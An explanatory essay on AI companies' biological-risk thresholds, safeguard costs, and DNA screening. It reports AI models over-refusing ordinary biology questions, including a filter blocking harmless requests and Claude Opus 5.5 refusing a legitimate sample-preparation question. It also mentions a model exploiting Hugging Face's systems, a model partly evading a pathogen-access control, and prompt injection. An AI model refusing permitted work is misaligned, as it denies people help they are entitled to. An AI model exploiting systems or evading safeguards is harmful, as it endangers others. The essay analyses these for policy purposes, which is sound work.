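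Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It did so even though the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

In testing, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at solving virology problems, and it scored below the median expert at correcting published laboratory methods. SecureBio's testers put it at about the level of o3, but better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources. Seven specialists who spent three to five hours each with an unrestricted version thought it would most help graduate students and scientists moving between fields. They also found errors that could set a partly trained person back by months. Since the High threshold concerns novices, these results were fairly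 weak evidence that the model had crossed it.

OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model over it without any single release looking like a large advance. This is a sensible reason not to wait for a dramatic result, but it doesn't show where the threshold should be, because OpenAI could have made the same argument one model earlier or later.

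OpenAI has since applied the rule more widely. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. When OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities, it cited its 2025 preparations for biology as a precedent in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

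### How a small chance becomes a large number

The argument for acting despite uncertainty relies on the scale of the possible harm. Anthropic places AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledges that its staff disagree about how large the risk is. The following calculation uses invented figures, not estimates of the real risk, to show why a low probability can still matter.

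Suppose that, without AI, there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills a million people:

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

The 1,000 expected deaths a year are an average over a very long period, and in almost every year nobody would die. If AI multiplied the chance of an attack by 1.4, which is close to the combined estimate for a typical task in Active Site's laboratory trial, expected deaths would rise by 400 a year, to 1,400.

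| Change to the example | Expected deaths without AI | Deaths added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 400 |
| The yearly chance is 0.01% | 100 | 40 |
| The yearly chance is 1% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| The attack kills 10,000 people | 10 | 4 |
| The attack kills 100 million people | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| AI multiplies the chance by 1.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| AI multiplies the chance by 2.62 (top of the trial's range) | 1,000 | 1,620 |
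| AI multiplies the chance by 0.74 (bottom of the range) | 1,000 | −260 |

Trials of novices can narrow only the estimate of the multiplier, the part of the calculation that concerns AI. Reasonable people disagree about the yearly chance and the death toll by factors of ten or a hundred, so two people who accept the same trial result may still disagree widely about how much danger it implies.

Applying the 1.4 figure to a whole attack is also the least defensible step in the calculation. The trial's estimate is for beginners doing one task in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. A real attack has several stages, and AI's overall effect depends on all of them. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, it would multiply the overall chance by 1.4³, or about 2.7, and add about 1,740 expected deaths. If the attacker could not complete one of the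 other stages even with AI, it would add none.

The multiplier also applies only to the people AI helps. If novices account for a tenth of the yearly chance, and states or trained scientists for the rest, a model that helps only novices adds 40 deaths a year in this example. But the effect could be larger than 1.4 if more people tried because the task was easier. The trial could not measure that because the researchers told participants what to attempt.

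Safeguards cannot prevent more deaths than AI would otherwise cause. Suppose a company's filters stop half of the attackers its model would have helped, but half of those stopped then get the same help from a model without filters. The filters would prevent a quarter of the added deaths, or 100 of the 400 each year.

### Acting before there is proof

A company can add safeguards to a harmless model, or release a dangerous one without them. On a simple view, safeguards are worth having when

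probability that the model is dangerous × harm that the safeguards would then prevent > cost of the safeguards.

If the harm safeguards would prevent is 500 times their cost, they are worth adding whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.2 percent. A company that waited until danger was more likely than not would add them far too late. This is the best justification for requiring safeguards when testers cannot rule out danger.

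Under this rule, the probability needed to justify a restriction falls as the imagined catastrophe grows, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster can justify almost any restriction. The rule is useful only if there is some evidence that the danger is real and the safeguards are easy enough to abandon if the fear proves mistaken. Anthropic came reasonably close to meeting these conditions in 2025. It had better results than for earlier models, its filters were narrow, and it had said it might withdraw them.

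Defenders of the 2025 decisions stress the harm that delay could cause. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying that the company could not be sure ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk" and called this kind of precaution essential.

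Proof may come too late because laboratory trials such as Active Site's lag well behind the newest models, and conclusive proof might be an attack. OpenAI argues in a footnote to its framework that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

Critics reply that AI companies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The fullest recent version of this argument is Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist. The biologist argues that all technology has good and bad uses, so anyone who wants restrictions must show that AI's balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad. The biologist adds that progress in biology depends on slow experiments with living systems, which more intelligence cannot replace. If so, this limits how much AI can help weapon makers as well as drug companies.

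The biologist's best point is that outsiders cannot inspect the biological tests whose results Anthropic uses to justify refusing people's requests. The post instead examines a public Anthropic benchmark for analysing biological data and reports several mistakes in its questions and answers. These mistakes are weak evidence about the private tests, which cover other subjects. The author also used another AI model for some of the checks and admitted that some criticisms might be wrong. The post is mainly an argument against government regulation, which should require better evidence than a company needs to restrict its own product, because regulation restricts everyone.

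Anthropic's position has become harder to defend on precaution alone, because its claims have grown stronger. In 2025 it said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed more protection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company's assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, with abilities the actor could not find elsewhere. That is a positive claim about marginal risk, so a reader can fairly ask for the comparison behind it. Anthropic could publish the two groups' scores without the dangerous details, as RAND did.

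### The standard of proof for other risks

OpenAI has given the most explicit account of how it chooses which risks to track. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** it is possible to describe how a model would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the relevant ability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
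- **Net new:** people could not have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The five criteria do not include whether the harm has ever happened or how likely it is. A risk can therefore qualify mainly because the harm would be severe, which favors including biological risk.

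Severity alone does not explain OpenAI's choices, however, because the same revision moved nuclear weapons off the main list. OpenAI explained that building a nuclear weapon would require secret expertise, specialised equipment and nuclear material, and that nobody can fully study the problem without classified information. Anthropic argues that the equivalent barriers in biology have been falling because DNA has become cheaper to make and laboratory kits more standard. A difference in physical barriers is a good reason to rank biology above nuclear weapons.

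That reason applies less clearly to radiological weapons, which OpenAI also moved off the list and said little about separately. Amazon's later planning trial found more uplift for radiological weapons than for biological ones. Uplift therefore doesn't justify putting biological risk ahead of radiological risk, and the case for doing so would have to rest on potential deaths. A radiological weapon would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic, so OpenAI may still have the order right.

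Evidence of cyberattack risk includes an incident involving a real company's systems. When OpenAI announced its concern about Astra, it mentioned that another of its models had earlier exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nothing comparable exists for biology, where researchers have to use harmless substitutes and written plans. A break-in still falls far short of thousands of deaths, so the main uncertainty about a cyberattack is how much damage it would do, while for a biological attack it is whether the attacker would succeed.

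By 2026 cyber risk was prompting a more demanding response than biological risk, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring required computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models used. Its reasons included Astra's test results and the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was worried about its own models' behaviour as well as human attackers, so not all of this response can be attributed to cyber misuse.

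Persuasion is the hardest case for the companies to explain, because researchers can safely test whether talking to a model changes volunteers' opinions. Such a test is much closer to the feared harm than a written virology test is to a biological attack.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing its definition of severe harm. It is difficult to trace thousands of deaths to a change in opinion, and a misled public can sometimes correct itself. The company also argued that many of the remedies were for society to provide. It already banned using its products to manipulate political views and supported state laws on labelling AI-made content. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through such rules and by investigating misuse.

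These are fair reasons to rank persuasion below biology, but not to leave it out. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its second list, which covers research categories, as it did with nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was not on that list, and he thought it was generally a mistake for a company to defend only against threats it can describe in detail. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that AI's persuasive abilities were "still a contested issue" in politics. OpenAI now covers harmful manipulation in its legal framework, but calls its approach exploratory and has set no levels for it.

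| Risk | Best evidence about models | Main uncertainty | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Expert-level scores on written tests; mixed results from trials with people | Whether an attacker could turn the help into a weapon | Safeguards as a precaution since July 2025 |
| Cyberattack | A model's exploitation of a real company, Hugging Face | How much damage an attack would cause | A training pause and costly monitoring in 2026 |
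| Persuasion | Experiments can measure changes in real people's opinions | Whether the effects could add up to severe harm | Usage rules and monitoring, with no threshold |

The case for ranking biological risk first therefore depends on its worst case, because researchers can observe more directly what models do in cyberattack and persuasion. In mid-2025, that worst case was enough to rank biological risk above cyberattack, where OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent below High. By late 2026, it supported treating the two as equals.

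### What the safeguards cost

The priority given to biological risk most clearly hurts people with legitimate questions about biology. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that most of them were harmless. The system passed these requests to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the filter, so the block let everyone else use the model sooner.

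The filter often blocked plainly harmless requests. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the over-blocking a running joke and quoted an observer who said that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, which in its own tests cut biology requests sent to the weaker Opus 5 by about 85 percent. Healthcare workers and students benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

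Good and bad research can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that, for much the same reason, the company erred on the side of caution in the misuse cases it published in September 2026.

Researchers refused by one model can sometimes get an answer from another. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models a question about preparing patient samples for genetic sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four models with downloadable weights answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, scored their reports between 60 and 85 percent, depending on the model and its settings. The older Opus 5 scored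 75 percent. The test used only one question and one marker, but the result fits a wider complaint. Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that safeguards "often restrict benevolent use". NTI had praised OpenAI's precaution a year earlier, so the complaint does not come only from opponents of safeguards.

Nobody has measured how much the refusals have slowed research, but another invented example shows that the delay could matter. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by two weeks would lead to about 380 deaths, almost as many as AI added in a year in the earlier calculation. A refusal by one model would rarely delay a treatment that long, especially when the user gets an answer from a slightly weaker one. But deaths from slower research belong in the same calculation as the lives that safeguards might save.

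Exemptions from the safeguards help some organisations more than others. In 2025 Anthropic offered them to organisations it had an established relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. A large drug company can meet these conditions more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that gives life scientists access to several models with looser safeguards.

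Biological thresholds also restrict open-weight models more than closed ones, even when companies apply them equally. Anthropic can run a filter on every conversation with Claude, but a developer that releases its model's weights cannot enforce one on other people's computers. If a model meant for open release might be dangerous, its developer has to remove the dangerous ability in training, show that the model adds little to what others already offer, or keep the weights private. This heavier restriction may be right if the danger is real, since nobody can recall released weights, but if the danger is small, the public loses cheap models that researchers can study and adapt.

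Open models also weaken the case for safeguards on closed ones. The anonymous biologist argued that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to new abilities by less than a year. Even a short delay would give governments and vaccine makers some time to prepare. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

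Of the possible harms of prioritizing biology, reduced work on other risks is the hardest to establish, because companies do not publish what they spend on each risk. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's human testers concentrated on biology and on prompt injection, in which text on a website tricks a model into following hidden instructions. A critic who reviews companies' safety claims complained that OpenAI said nothing about misalignment in that release. Biology could have taken up attention that misalignment needed, or OpenAI could simply have had less to report on misalignment. OpenAI's cyber measures of 2026 suggest that its work on biology did not stop it from acting on other risks, and may have given it useful practice.

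### Guarding the model or screening DNA orders

If the main drawback of safeguards on models is that they refuse questions, it may be better to screen DNA orders instead. The many companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism. Unlike safeguards on a model, screening works whichever model a customer used, including a downloaded one, and leaves scientists free to ask anything they like.

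DNA screening also has gaps, because it only helps if the attacker needs to order DNA and cannot find a supplier that doesn't check. Models might also help people get past the checks, so safeguards on models can protect the screening system too. SecureBio's assessment of ChatGPT agent included a computer-based task that required getting around an existing control on access to pathogens, and the model partly succeeded. Anthropic now tests its models for the ability to evade DNA screening.

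Even if screening is the better barrier, an AI company cannot impose it on DNA suppliers. A company can control its own model immediately, but universal screening needs governments to make and enforce rules. Anthropic has welcomed US plans to strengthen screening. A company worried enough about biological risk to refuse students' questions has good reason to lobby for screening too.

Most recent policy work recommends using both. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures, including controls on materials and on the most sensitive biological data, and better preparation for outbreaks to deter attacks. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She proposed giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the riskiest data, since closing it off completely would slow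 research. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also concludes that no single defence will be enough. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats DNA screening as one part of a plan that also covers AI models, detecting outbreaks, identifying attackers and responding quickly.

Layering safeguards helps as long as they fail for different reasons. If filters on models and DNA screening each stopped 80 percent of attackers independently, 4 percent would get past both, compared with 20 percent for either alone. But an attacker skilled enough to defeat one may well be able to defeat the other, and someone using an unfiltered open model faces only the screening. As open models improve, more of the protection will have to come from DNA suppliers, laboratories and public health, and strict filters on closed models will add less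 safety while hindering biologists just as much.
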